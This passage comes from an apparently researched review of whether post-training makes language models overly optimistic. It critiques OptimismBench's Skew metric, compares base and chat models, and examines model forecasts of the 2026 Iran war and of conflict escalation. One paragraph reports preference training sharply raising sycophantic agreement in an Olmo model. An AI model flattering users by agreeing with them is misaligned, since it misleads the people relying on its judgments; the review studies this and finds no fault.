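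Five of the six chatbots improved, though none passed. The totals don't show whether the chatbots became more open about risks, since a chatbot gains just as many points by asking about the user's goals. Each score is also based on only three answers. Changing one answer from "yes" to "no" on one criterion lowers a chatbot's score by about 1.7 points, so four or five such changes would explain Gemini's fall.

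Every request in these tests was for advice, not for an estimate of how likely peace was. The tests therefore measure how responsibly chatbots advise people in danger, but they show little about whether chatbots are too optimistic about when wars will end.

### Poverty and inequality

The evidence on poverty is limited. The only study here that covers solutions is a smaller second test in which Peter and colleagues asked the base models and large tuned models from the same families for the best way to solve poverty and homelessness.

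Post-training narrowed the range of answers, as it did for climate change. The average distance between key terms, which is zero when all the terms are identical, fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning retraining for workers rose about 11-fold. The odds of mentioning landlord law reform fell about 22-fold, and the odds of mentioning pensions fell about 27-fold.

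The basic income result doesn't fit the view that tuned models are cautious and avoid large changes, since a guaranteed income for everyone would be one of the biggest changes to a welfare state in generations. The wording may partly explain the result, because one version of the prompt asked how to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", which nearly describes a basic income. The base models were given the same wording, but tuned models probably follow requests more literally. The tuned models were also much larger, so the test can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

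*Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested how models explain why a person succeeds or fails. When the scenario involved only one person, models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to outside circumstances. These generous explanations could make success look more achievable than it is for people who start with very little. They could equally support a gloomy view of poverty, in which circumstances keep people down whatever they do. The explanations also varied with the person's gender, nationality, religion and race.

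These studies don't cover models' predictions, such as whether poverty will fall over the next decade or whether a poor child will earn more than their parents. Until someone compares such predictions with past trends, claims that chatbots are too optimistic about inequality are mostly guesswork.

### Happy endings in fiction

Models have more freedom when writing fiction than when giving advice, because a story can end in disaster. Their stories can also be compared with those people write.

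Models tend to write nicer stories than people do. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science fiction and found that they were more positive in models' stories than in human ones. Hostile characters were also less closely connected in the models' stories. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which covers eight models from four families, found that models "play it safe" and tie up loose ends. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models' stories were uniformly more pleasant and less exciting than human ones.

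*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) hypothesizes that models inherit the habit of resolving conflicts from their training text, which could explain their optimism without any influence from raters. Stories often end with an insight or a transformation, as does much nonfiction. A model that has learned this pattern might therefore end an essay about a civil war on a note of reconciliation.

Training text alone doesn't explain why the models' stories are nicer than the human ones, since a model that copied the patterns in its training text should write equally nice ones. Preference training could exaggerate those patterns, but so could a model's tendency to choose the most typical continuation. If 60% of human stories end happily, a model that always chooses the most common kind of ending will end all of its stories happily.

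The survey also cites a study that counts against the simplest version of the rater explanation, that models write tidy endings because raters prefer them. Readers in the study found human endings more surprising than models' endings and also preferred them. If raters share that taste, this explanation is unlikely, although raters who compare two models' stories may never see a human ending.

Stories are better evidence of how models frame problems than of what they predict, since a novelist can write an ending in which the planet is saved and still expect 3 degrees of warming. The stories suggest that models tend towards resolution even when nobody has asked them for a solution.

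### Preference training and its rivals

The table sets out what each study measured, whether its prompts asked for solutions and what it used for comparison.

| Study | What it measured | Asked for solutions or advice? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ven and colleagues | Types of solution, blame, political caution | In some prompts | Other chatbots |
| Peter and colleagues | Which solutions appear | Yes | Base models |
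| Kunkel and colleagues | Concern, beliefs, recommended behaviour | In some questions | German survey |
| *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* | Concern | No | Human survey |
| ScholarPeer | Choice between policies | Yes | Same trade-off, presented as new |
| IFIT | Quality of advice, including warnings | Yes | Professional standards |
| *Talent or Luck?* | Explanations of success and failure | No | People of different backgrounds |
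| Studies of fiction | Tone, relationships, endings | No | Human stories |

None of these studies compared a stated chance of success with the evidence. Only the comparison with base models can connect any of these habits to post-training, and it supports only the fairly narrow claim that post-training changes which solutions models mention. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Peter and colleagues used each developer's finished model, which combines the effects of imitating example answers and preference training. The base models also received a differently worded prompt, an unfinished sentence to continue, because they don't reliably follow instructions.

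Kunkel and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They found more variation among several German-tuned models built on the same Llama model, and suggest that differences in later training may explain it. If so, post-training can noticeably change a model's environmental attitudes, but the change could make it either gloomier or more hopeful.

Besides training, a finished chatbot's answers depend on its system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers place before the user's message. When IFIT added a paragraph to stand in for these instructions, the chatbots' score for disclosing risks more than doubled without retraining. Better system prompts could therefore explain some of the improvement between 2025 and 2026, and poor ones could explain some of the original failure to mention danger. Testing the models without a system prompt would remove this cause, but the results would describe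 a chatbot that most people never use.

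## Whether models grow more optimistic after post-training

The clearest test of the hypothesis would be to compare the probabilities a model gives to good outcomes before and after post-training. *OptimismBench*, published by Cho and Koshiyama in July 2026, comes closest. They report that 14 of 16 finished models are optimistic and that post-training determines whether a model leans optimistic or pessimistic, but their score mostly measures something other than optimism.

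### Sixty scenarios, asked both ways

The test has 60 short scenarios, ten each on study, work projects, business, everyday life, health habits and public policy. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate reading of the scenario, the chance that the student does not. The scenarios contain no statistics, and Cho and Koshiyama wrote them so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%. None is about war or poverty. The policy scenarios cover topics such as congestion pricing, rural broadband and wetland restoration.

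The researchers instructed each model to rely only on the scenario and ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. The model replied with a whole number from 0 to 100, followed by a sentence or two of reasoning. Each model answered each question five to ten times. The researchers left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals, but including them would have changed each model's score by at most 1.3 points.

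As a formula, the Skew introduced earlier is:

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Across all the scenarios, 14 models had positive average scores, between +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) and +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7, though Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The smallest model had the highest score at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the pattern was reversed at Mistral.

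In checks on a few of the models, rewording the instructions or changing the sampling randomness never reversed a score's sign. Adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10, but GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative.

### Eleven models before and after

Cho and Koshiyama also gave the scenarios to 11 base models and to the chat versions that developers had made from them.

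| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
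| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models. Even taken at face value, these results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that post-training makes models more optimistic regardless of which developer does it.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that differences in the training recipes explain the split. In their account, Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more heavily, while Llama's rewarded helpfulness. Gemma 2 learned partly from a larger conversational model. They offer these explanations as hypotheses to test. If learning from a larger model caused Gemma's jump, raters' choices did not cause the biggest change in the table.

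Some of the base scores are unreliable because base models often fail to answer in the required format. The researchers could read only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models. They report that the failures were unrelated to whether the question named a good or a bad outcome, so the failures are less likely to have distorted the scores. They could read only about 11% of the answers from Mistral's base model, which makes that comparison nearly useless. They present the Mistral and Gemma comparisons as pilots.

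If post-training were equally likely to raise or lower Skew, the chance of it falling in all five Qwen models would be 1 in 32, and the chance of it rising in all four Llama models would be 1 in 16. These figures overstate the evidence, because models from one family share much of their training, so they aren't independent trials.

### What Skew measures

Skew depends only on the sum of the two probabilities, so it can miss optimism entirely, as in the earlier example of 80% and 20%. Overestimating failure also raises the score as much as overestimating success does.

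In the paper's abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that forecast hopeful, but its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is −8, and Cho and Koshiyama describe the response as pessimistic.

A little algebra separates the two things that the score mixes. Suppose a model has a single estimate of the chance of success, *m*, and adds the same amount of yes-bias, *b*, to whichever outcome the question names:

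P(good) = *m* + *b*

P(bad) = (100 − *m*) + *b*

Adding the two lines gives a Skew of 2*b*. The estimate *m*, which is where any optimism would be, has cancelled out. Subtracting the second line from the first recovers it:

*m* = (P(good) + 100 − P(bad)) / 2

This implied chance of success is 77.5% for the startup and 76% for the student. The next table applies the formula to the six models for which Cho and Koshiyama give both average probabilities. These averages come from a pilot with five runs per question.

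| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The models' Skews differ by up to 21 points, but their implied chances of success differ by at most five. The order also changes: Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the paper labels optimistic, have slightly lower implied chances than Sonnet, which it labels pessimistic. Gaps of about a point mean little here. In a separate test, when the evidence in a scenario became steadily more favourable or unfavourable, models' estimates moved in the wrong direction roughly 30% of the time.

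The algebra assumes that yes-bias is equally strong for good and bad outcomes, which may be wrong. If a model inflates its estimate only when the question names a good outcome, optimism does raise Skew. But Skew alone can't distinguish a model that gives 60% for success and 50% for failure from one that gives 50% for success and 60% for failure. Both have a Skew of +10, though their implied chances of success are 55% and 45%.

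Cho and Koshiyama say that asking each question both ways separates optimism from this kind of over-agreement. That would work only if they compared the two probabilities, but they add them, which combines the yes-bias from both questions. They also changed the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" and found shifts of less than two points in two models. This is a reasonable check for flattery but not for yes-bias, because the question still names one outcome.

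A proper control would use pairs in which neither outcome is better, such as whether the next speaker at a meeting will come from the north or the south of a town. Optimism can't affect these answers, so any positive Skew must come from yes-bias, and researchers could subtract it from the main result. The benchmark includes a few neutral questions about dice and cards, but models can calculate those answers, and every model had a Skew of zero on them.

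The implied chance also doesn't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama treat 50% as the neutral answer when they write that Sonnet "underestimates opportunities", but nothing in the scenarios makes 50% correct. One scenario is about whether someone will keep up a new exercise routine. If only a third of such people do, Sonnet's average of 43% would be too optimistic.

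Yes-bias can still mislead people. GPT-5.4-mini gives an average probability of 57% when asked whether a plan will succeed, and 56% when asked whether it will fail. The second answer implies a 44% chance of success. If people mostly ask about the outcome they hope for, they will get overly optimistic answers even from a model with no bias towards good outcomes.

### What the eleven pairs still show

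For the base and chat models, Cho and Koshiyama report Skew without the two probabilities behind it, so readers can't calculate the implied chances. Some of the changes in Skew look more like gains in consistency than growing optimism. The largest rise in the Llama family came from Llama-3.2-1B, whose two probabilities added up to about 66 in the base model and about 107 in the chat version, closer to the consistent total of 100. The total moved closer to 100 in five of the 11 model pairs and further from it in six.

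The 25-point rise in Llama-3.2-3B's Skew doesn't show whether the model became more optimistic. If both of its probabilities went from about 47% to about 59%, the implied chance of success stayed at 50%. If only the probability of success rose, from about 47% to about 72%, the implied chance went from 50% to about 63%. Only the second change would support the hypothesis, and it would do so strongly, but both changes produce almost the same Skew.

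Post-training clearly changes how these models answer a question and its opposite, but the direction of the change differs between families. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 models became more optimistic. The researchers could settle this by publishing the two averages for each model from data they already have.

### When the two answers do not add up

The probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite can also add up to less than 100%. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, about real events from a prediction market among Google employees, then reworded each event as its opposite and asked again. PaLM 2 gave the events an average probability of 25.3% and their opposites about 60.3%, a total of about 86%.

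By the Skew formula, PaLM 2 would score about −14, almost twice as far below zero as Sonnet, although the researchers did not sort the events into good and bad ones. Averaging its two readings of each event gives 32.5%, close to the 32.8% from the employees' market. A model's answers can therefore be badly inconsistent and still match a crowd's on average, which gives some support for using the implied chance.

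Pratt and colleagues also found that PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write its reasons first. In *OptimismBench*, models give the number before the reasons, so reversing the order might change the scores, at least for models that don't reason privately before answering.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" when answering yes-or-no questions in English, although Cho and Koshiyama cite it as evidence of a yes-bias. Braun tested for acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests, by giving five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and then as a yes-or-no question about the first label. In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second label. When Braun asked whether the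 models disagreed with the first label, four of the five again leaned towards "no", even though "no" now meant the opposite. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

This doesn't contradict the yes-bias in GPT-5.4-mini's numbers, because one-word answers may not behave like probabilities. But it means researchers can't assume a yes-bias or correct every model by the same amount.

The size of the inconsistency depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) examined Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. When the model wrote out its probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 100% by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers instead used the probabilities of the model's first output token, the gap was about 29 points.

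People do better on this measure. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), their estimates for two complementary events add up to 100% on average, with random errors in both directions. This is a problem for Skew as a measure of optimism, because if people are as optimistic as Sharot claims, their Skew is still about zero, and the benchmark would miss the bias it is named after.

### Recommendations, risks and a warning

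Cho and Koshiyama tried two other kinds of question on seven models and ten scenarios. When models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, every Skew was positive, from +16.2 to +42.3. When they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven Skews were negative, from −13.2 to −69.6, and Mistral Large's was +5.5. They conclude that the same model can be optimistic about opportunities and cautious in its recommendations.

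The formula fits these questions even less well. An opportunity and a risk can both be important, so their ratings need not add up to 100. A model that rates both at 70 gets a Skew of +40 without being more hopeful than worried. Llama 3.3's score of −69.6 for recommendations means its two ratings added up to only about 30, so it was reluctant to recommend either course, whereas a cautious adviser would have rated not acting highly. It is also unclear which question about opportunities the models answered, since the main text describes ratings from 0 to 100 but the appendix prints a prompt that asks for three factors, each labelled positive, negative or neutral.

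Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether a warning could remove the bias. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding. Since the model's Skew was +10.0, they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

That comparison doesn't work. If the estimates for both outcomes fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2, or nearly three-quarters, while the implied chance of success would stay the same. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise those for bad ones. If it changed both by ten points, the mean estimate and the Skew would stay the same, although the implied chance would fall by ten points. The small change in GPT-5.4's mean is therefore poor evidence of whether the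 warning reduced its optimism.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

An older test looks for optimism in how models learn. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) had language models play a gambling game with four casinos, each with two slot machines. Each machine paid a dollar either 75% or 25% of the time. The models made 96 visits in total and were given a list of earlier results.

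The researchers then fitted a standard learning rule to the choices. The rule gives each machine an expected value, V, and changes it after every result:

change in V = α × (result − V)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a result moves the expectation, V. Here α takes one value after results that are better than expected and another after results that are worse, and the optimism score is the first value minus the second. Suppose V starts at 0.50 and the two rates are 0.6 and 0.2. A win raises V to 0.80, and a loss then lowers it only to 0.64, so the player expects more from the machine than at the start.

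Six of the seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, had a very strong bias of this kind. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test whether preference training affected this bias, but they found that models with such training were more human-like overall and had confidence that better matched their accuracy.

Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones may not be a mistake. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found this bias in language models, and also in simulated agents trained to earn as much as possible in similar games. In such games, the bias helps a player who has found a good machine stay with it after one loss, but a forecaster gets no comparable benefit from underweighting a failed ceasefire.

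Models can also respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models new evidence about patients and measured how far their estimates of risk moved. Evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimates further than matched evidence of improvement did, by 4.8 points when the evidence was subtle and 19.7 points when it was strong. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. With strong evidence, models reacted more to bad news in 67% of cases and more to good news in 27%. This may reflect medical writing, in which missing a danger is the worse error, but it shows that optimistic learning in a casino game doesn't carry over to every subject.

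### Leniency towards weak research

Unlike these tests, *SoundnessBench* has an outside standard for each answer. Its researchers extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. They classed 641 proposals as sound and 458 as weak based on the conference reviewers' scores, and excluded those with middling scores. Twelve models read each hypothesis and its planned experiments, and judged whether the work was rigorous.

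On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. Overall, they approved about 84% of the proposals, though only 58% were sound, a gap of about 26 percentage points.

The reviewers had seen complete papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models were not given. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same material the models had. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound.

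A harsher prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. Approvals of weak proposals fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones fell to 36.2%. The models approved about 29% of the set, which was 29 points too few, and GPT-5.4 approved none of the sound proposals. The harsher prompt mostly made the models less willing to approve any proposal. The gap between their approval rates for sound and weak proposals, which reflects how well they told the two apart, was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the harsh one. But Claude Opus 4.6's gap widened from 25 points to 39.

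The researchers suggest that models may take approval to mean only that a proposal has no fundamental flaw. If so, this leniency may not reflect a belief that weak research will succeed. In one case, GPT-5.4 noted that a proposal for more efficient speech processing had no plan to measure efficiency, but approved it anyway. It could still recognise gross flaws. When the researchers replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, its approvals fell from 77 to 1.

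The base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B were about equally lenient with the ordinary prompt. With the harsh prompt, the base model approved 3.4% of sound proposals and the tuned version approved 17.2%. Post-training seems to have made this model a little less prone to rejecting everything under a harsh prompt, without making it more lenient by default. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it comes from only one model, and from the family whose Skew fell after post-training.

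### Which stage of training changes a model

Comparing base models with chat models cannot isolate the effect of preference training, even with a perfect measure of optimism, because the other stages of post-training could also change a chat model's probabilities.

Models also learn to follow instructions during post-training, which complicates comparisons with the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested Olmo 2 7B, an open model, at four points in its training. The base model failed a recall task 194 times in 400. It failed 58 times after imitation training, 49 after preference training, and 48 at the end of training. A base model that struggles this much may also give probabilities that are partly noise, in which case some of the measured effect of post-training would be the removal of that noise.

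The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo and Tülu models, releases copies, called checkpoints, saved after each stage of training. Researchers could test for changes in optimism by asking all four checkpoints the same forecasting questions, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Researchers have tested other traits this way, and the traits don't all change at the same stage.

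Sycophancy is probably the trait most closely related to optimism. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training and stayed high afterwards. A GPT model had judged some of the training pairs. Others were the unjudged pairs mentioned earlier, which set a large Qwen model's answers against a tiny one's. Training only on the unjudged pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged ones. Preference training can therefore strengthen a trait that no rater preferred, so a jump in optimism at this stage wouldn't prove that raters prefer optimistic answers.

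The content of the preference pairs also matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct was flat through imitation training and jumped at preference training. In the Think version of Olmo 3 32B, which went through the same sequence of stages, this preference stayed near the base model's level. The Think model's pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat replies. If optimism behaves similarly, a developer could use preference training for mathematics without making the model's forecasts more optimistic.

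Preference training may work partly by giving a model's existing features more influence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studied an internal signal in Olmo 2 32B that distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant states. The signal hardly changed after the base model's training, but the model's choices followed it much more closely after preference training. Optimism could arise in the same way if a model's existing distinction between good and bad outcomes began to influence the probabilities it gives, but the study didn't test forecasts.

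Other faults grow at several stages of post-training, and training on checkable tasks does not always reduce them. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the share of Tülu 3's answers that were confidently wrong rose from 0.28% to 1.16% after imitation training, then rose further at both later stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's overall bias score rose from 35.8% after imitation training to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after training on checkable tasks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that the final stage made Tülu and Olmo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters more likely to follow a cue in the prompt, but had almost no effect on a Tülu model with 70 billion.

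Some traits barely change. On a standard test of social stereotypes, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports scores for Olmo 2 1B of 0.591 after imitation training, 0.599 after preference training and about 0.594 at the end. Because results vary so much between traits, we can't use them to predict how optimism would change.

Comparing checkpoints can also mislead, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. A jump in optimism after preference training might depend on the example answers the model imitated earlier. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reduced this problem by training models through different sequences of stages and, in most cases, starting the last stage from a model with no strong preference either way. To study optimism, researchers could take one model that has finished imitation training and train each of three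 copies on different preference data. The chosen answers would be more hopeful than the rejected ones in the first set, less hopeful in the second, and equally hopeful in the third.

They would also need to report the probabilities of good and bad outcomes separately. Suppose a base model gives the civil war a 14% chance of ending within a year and an 82% chance of continuing. These figures become 20% and 92% after imitation training, then 28% and 84% after preference training. The implied chance of peace goes from 16% to 14% and then to 22%, so the increase came entirely from preference training. Skew alone would suggest that imitation training made the model optimistic and preference training had no effect, because it goes from −4 to +12 and then stays at +12.

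## Forecasts of events that turn out badly

Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happened, unlike estimates for Cho and Koshiyama's invented scenarios. Forecasts of wars and recessions are a good test for unwarranted optimism, because an optimistic model should underestimate how likely these events are.

### Scores that leave out direction

Most forecasting studies report the Brier score. For each event, the outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

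Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 bad events a 20% chance, and 30 of them occur. Its signed error is 20 − 30, or −10 points, which is optimistic because the events are bad. A second model gives each event a 40% chance, so its signed error is +10 points, which is pessimistic. The Brier score squares each error, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too low or too high. It is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22 for the first model and 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.22 for the second.

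Expected calibration error has the same weakness. Researchers sort forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and, for each group, measure the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, ignoring their signs and giving larger groups more weight. Both models in the example have a calibration error of 10 points.

An optimistic lean also has little effect on the Brier score. If a calibrated forecaster shifts every probability by *d*, the score rises by *d*², so a lean of 10 points adds only 0.01. Optimism is even harder to detect when bad outcomes are rare. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can score well when most outcomes go the same way. If only 5% of a set of disasters happen, a model that gives each one a probability of zero gets a good score of 0.05, even though its forecasts are as optimistic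 as possible.

Measuring signed error takes a large sample. If the 100 events were independent and each had a 20% chance, 30 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so an error of −10 would probably not be bad luck. But events in a war aren't independent. One regional conflict can close an airspace, raise the oil price and draw in three neighbours within a week, so a model that misjudges the conflict will get all of these wrong.

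### Reluctance to predict change

Suppose a model's forecasts are 12 points too low for escalations and 4 points too low for ceasefires. The model would look optimistic in a study of escalations alone and pessimistic in a study of ceasefires alone. The average error, −8, reflects a tendency to underpredict change of either kind. The ceasefire error is 4 points above that average and the escalation error is 4 points below it, so the bias toward good outcomes is only 4 points.

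Even the −8 could have more than one cause. Both questions ask whether something will change, so a model that tends to answer "no" would underrate the chance of both changes. Braun found such a tendency in English, even when "no" meant the opposite. To separate this tendency from status quo bias, researchers also need questions that ask whether things will stay the same.

Let *o* be the model's optimism, *c* its lean towards change and *y* its yes-bias, all in points. If the three add up, the error differs for each kind of question. The last column gives an invented example that includes the errors of −4 and −12.

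| Question | Signed error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good change: will the war end? | *y* + *c* + *o* | −4 |
| Bad change: will the truce collapse? | *y* + *c* − *o* | −12 |
| Good continuation: will the truce hold? | *y* − *c* + *o* | +16 |
| Bad continuation: will the war go on? | *y* − *c* − *o* | +8 |

Optimism is half the difference between the average error on good outcomes (+6) and on bad ones (−2), or 4 points. The lean towards change is half the difference between the average error on changes (−8) and on continuations (+12), or −10 points. Yes-bias is the average of all four errors, or +2 points. This small yes-bias masked part of the 10-point reluctance to predict change.

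To collect all four kinds, researchers need only a set of wars and a set of truces, with two opposite questions about each one, such as "Will the truce collapse?" and "Will the truce hold?" The studies of conflict described next didn't do this, so it is somewhat unclear which bias they found.

### Five models at the start of a war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war with Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested forecasts of the war by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, whose training had all ended before the war began. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only news published before that moment. The models gave probabilities for 42 checkable questions and, at every moment, answered five open questions, including how and when the conflict would end.

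On the day before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean diplomatic resolution in their open-ended answers. But when Li and colleagues asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran, the same models put the chance at 75% to 90%. The open-ended answers were far more hopeful partly because the question asked for "the most probable pathway to de-escalation or resolution", which implied that one existed.

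As the fighting spread, the models' forecasts shifted from quick containment to a long, entrenched conflict that would end through exhaustion. At the outbreak, their estimates of when the fighting would first ease started at one or two weeks. By 6 March, most started at four weeks or more, and several models predicted a frozen conflict in the long run. GPT-5.4 still forecast meaningful de-escalation within two to four weeks.

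It is hard to say whether the early estimates were too optimistic. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, just under six weeks after the first strikes and within the ranges several models gave. An estimate of four to eight weeks was therefore about right for a truce, but it was much too optimistic for a lasting peace, because fighting resumed on 8 July.

People's expectations followed a similar course. Globes' *Polymarket punters predict when the war might end* reports that on 2 March, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 46% chance that the war would end by the end of March and a further 21% chance that it would end in April. President Trump spoke of "about four weeks". Shahid's *When Will the US–Iran War End?* (2026) reports that by 17 March the largest bets had moved to June. Sentinel, a group of human forecasters, estimated that American hostilities would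 end on 30 May, or on 12 August if the United States sent more than 1,000 troops into Iran. Specialists may have been less hopeful than traders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* concludes that the war validated much of what American analysts had predicted.

So the models' optimistic forecasts at the outbreak don't seem unique to machines. The models had also been given news full of officials' timetables, and may simply have repeated them.

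Human crowds have also given low probabilities to wars that then happened. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd at one point before the war put the chance of an Israeli strike on Iran by 7 March at 11%. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?*, the crowd's last forecast before the war of June 2025 was 29%. Two cases prove very little, and events given an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine. But they do show why a model's low forecast for a war that happened should be compared with human forecasts before anyone blames the model's training.

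On the checkable questions, Li and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the distance between forecast and outcome. The average was 0.72, but like the Brier score, it doesn't show whether the errors were optimistic or pessimistic. The study's discussion gives that detail for some questions, and those forecasts don't seem to lean towards good outcomes in general. The largest error was an average forecast of 82% that Iran would abandon its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done when the study ended in mid-March. The models also gave an average chance of 9% to the use of nuclear weapons. At the last of the 11 moments, after Iran had apologised to its neighbours, they put the chance that the war would become less intense at only about 23%.

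Signed error is hard to interpret here because most of the questions had no deadline. Li and colleagues counted an event as a "no" if it had not happened by their cutoff, which left at least a week for each question. A forecast of a development in April would therefore look wrong in March. This makes forecasts look too high for both good and bad events. All 42 questions also concern one war, so they provide much less information than 42 questions about separate conflicts would.

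### Escalation in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) reports a broader test covering 22 countries, most with active conflicts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were given a country's name and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths in armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. The main results cover 660 cases, 30 for each country, and deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of them.

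Nemkova grouped the countries by how many English-language news articles appeared for each violent event or protest. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. The table shows how often each model predicted escalation, calculated from Nemkova's accuracy figures for each group.

| Countries | Cases | Actual escalations | Predicted by GPT-4o | Predicted by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
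| 7 with little coverage | 210 | 53 | 145 | 210 |
| 11 in the middle | 330 | 74 | 128 | 211 |
| 4 with heavy coverage | 120 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| All 22 | 660 | 132 | 273 | 456 |

GPT-4o missed all five escalations in the heavily covered countries, four in Iran and one in Israel. This need not reflect optimism, because the models had to answer yes or no. A calibrated forecaster would answer "no" whenever the chance of escalation was below 50%, and only 4% of cases in these countries were escalations. One who knew little more than the country's name would have answered "no" in all 120 cases, as GPT-4o did.

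Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven neglected countries, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, and was wrong in 157 of them. Overall, GPT-4o predicted escalation about twice as often as it happened, and Llama about three and a half times as often. If a forecast of escalation counts as 100% and a forecast of no escalation as 0%, GPT-4o's signed error is +21 points and Llama's is +49, both large errors towards pessimism.

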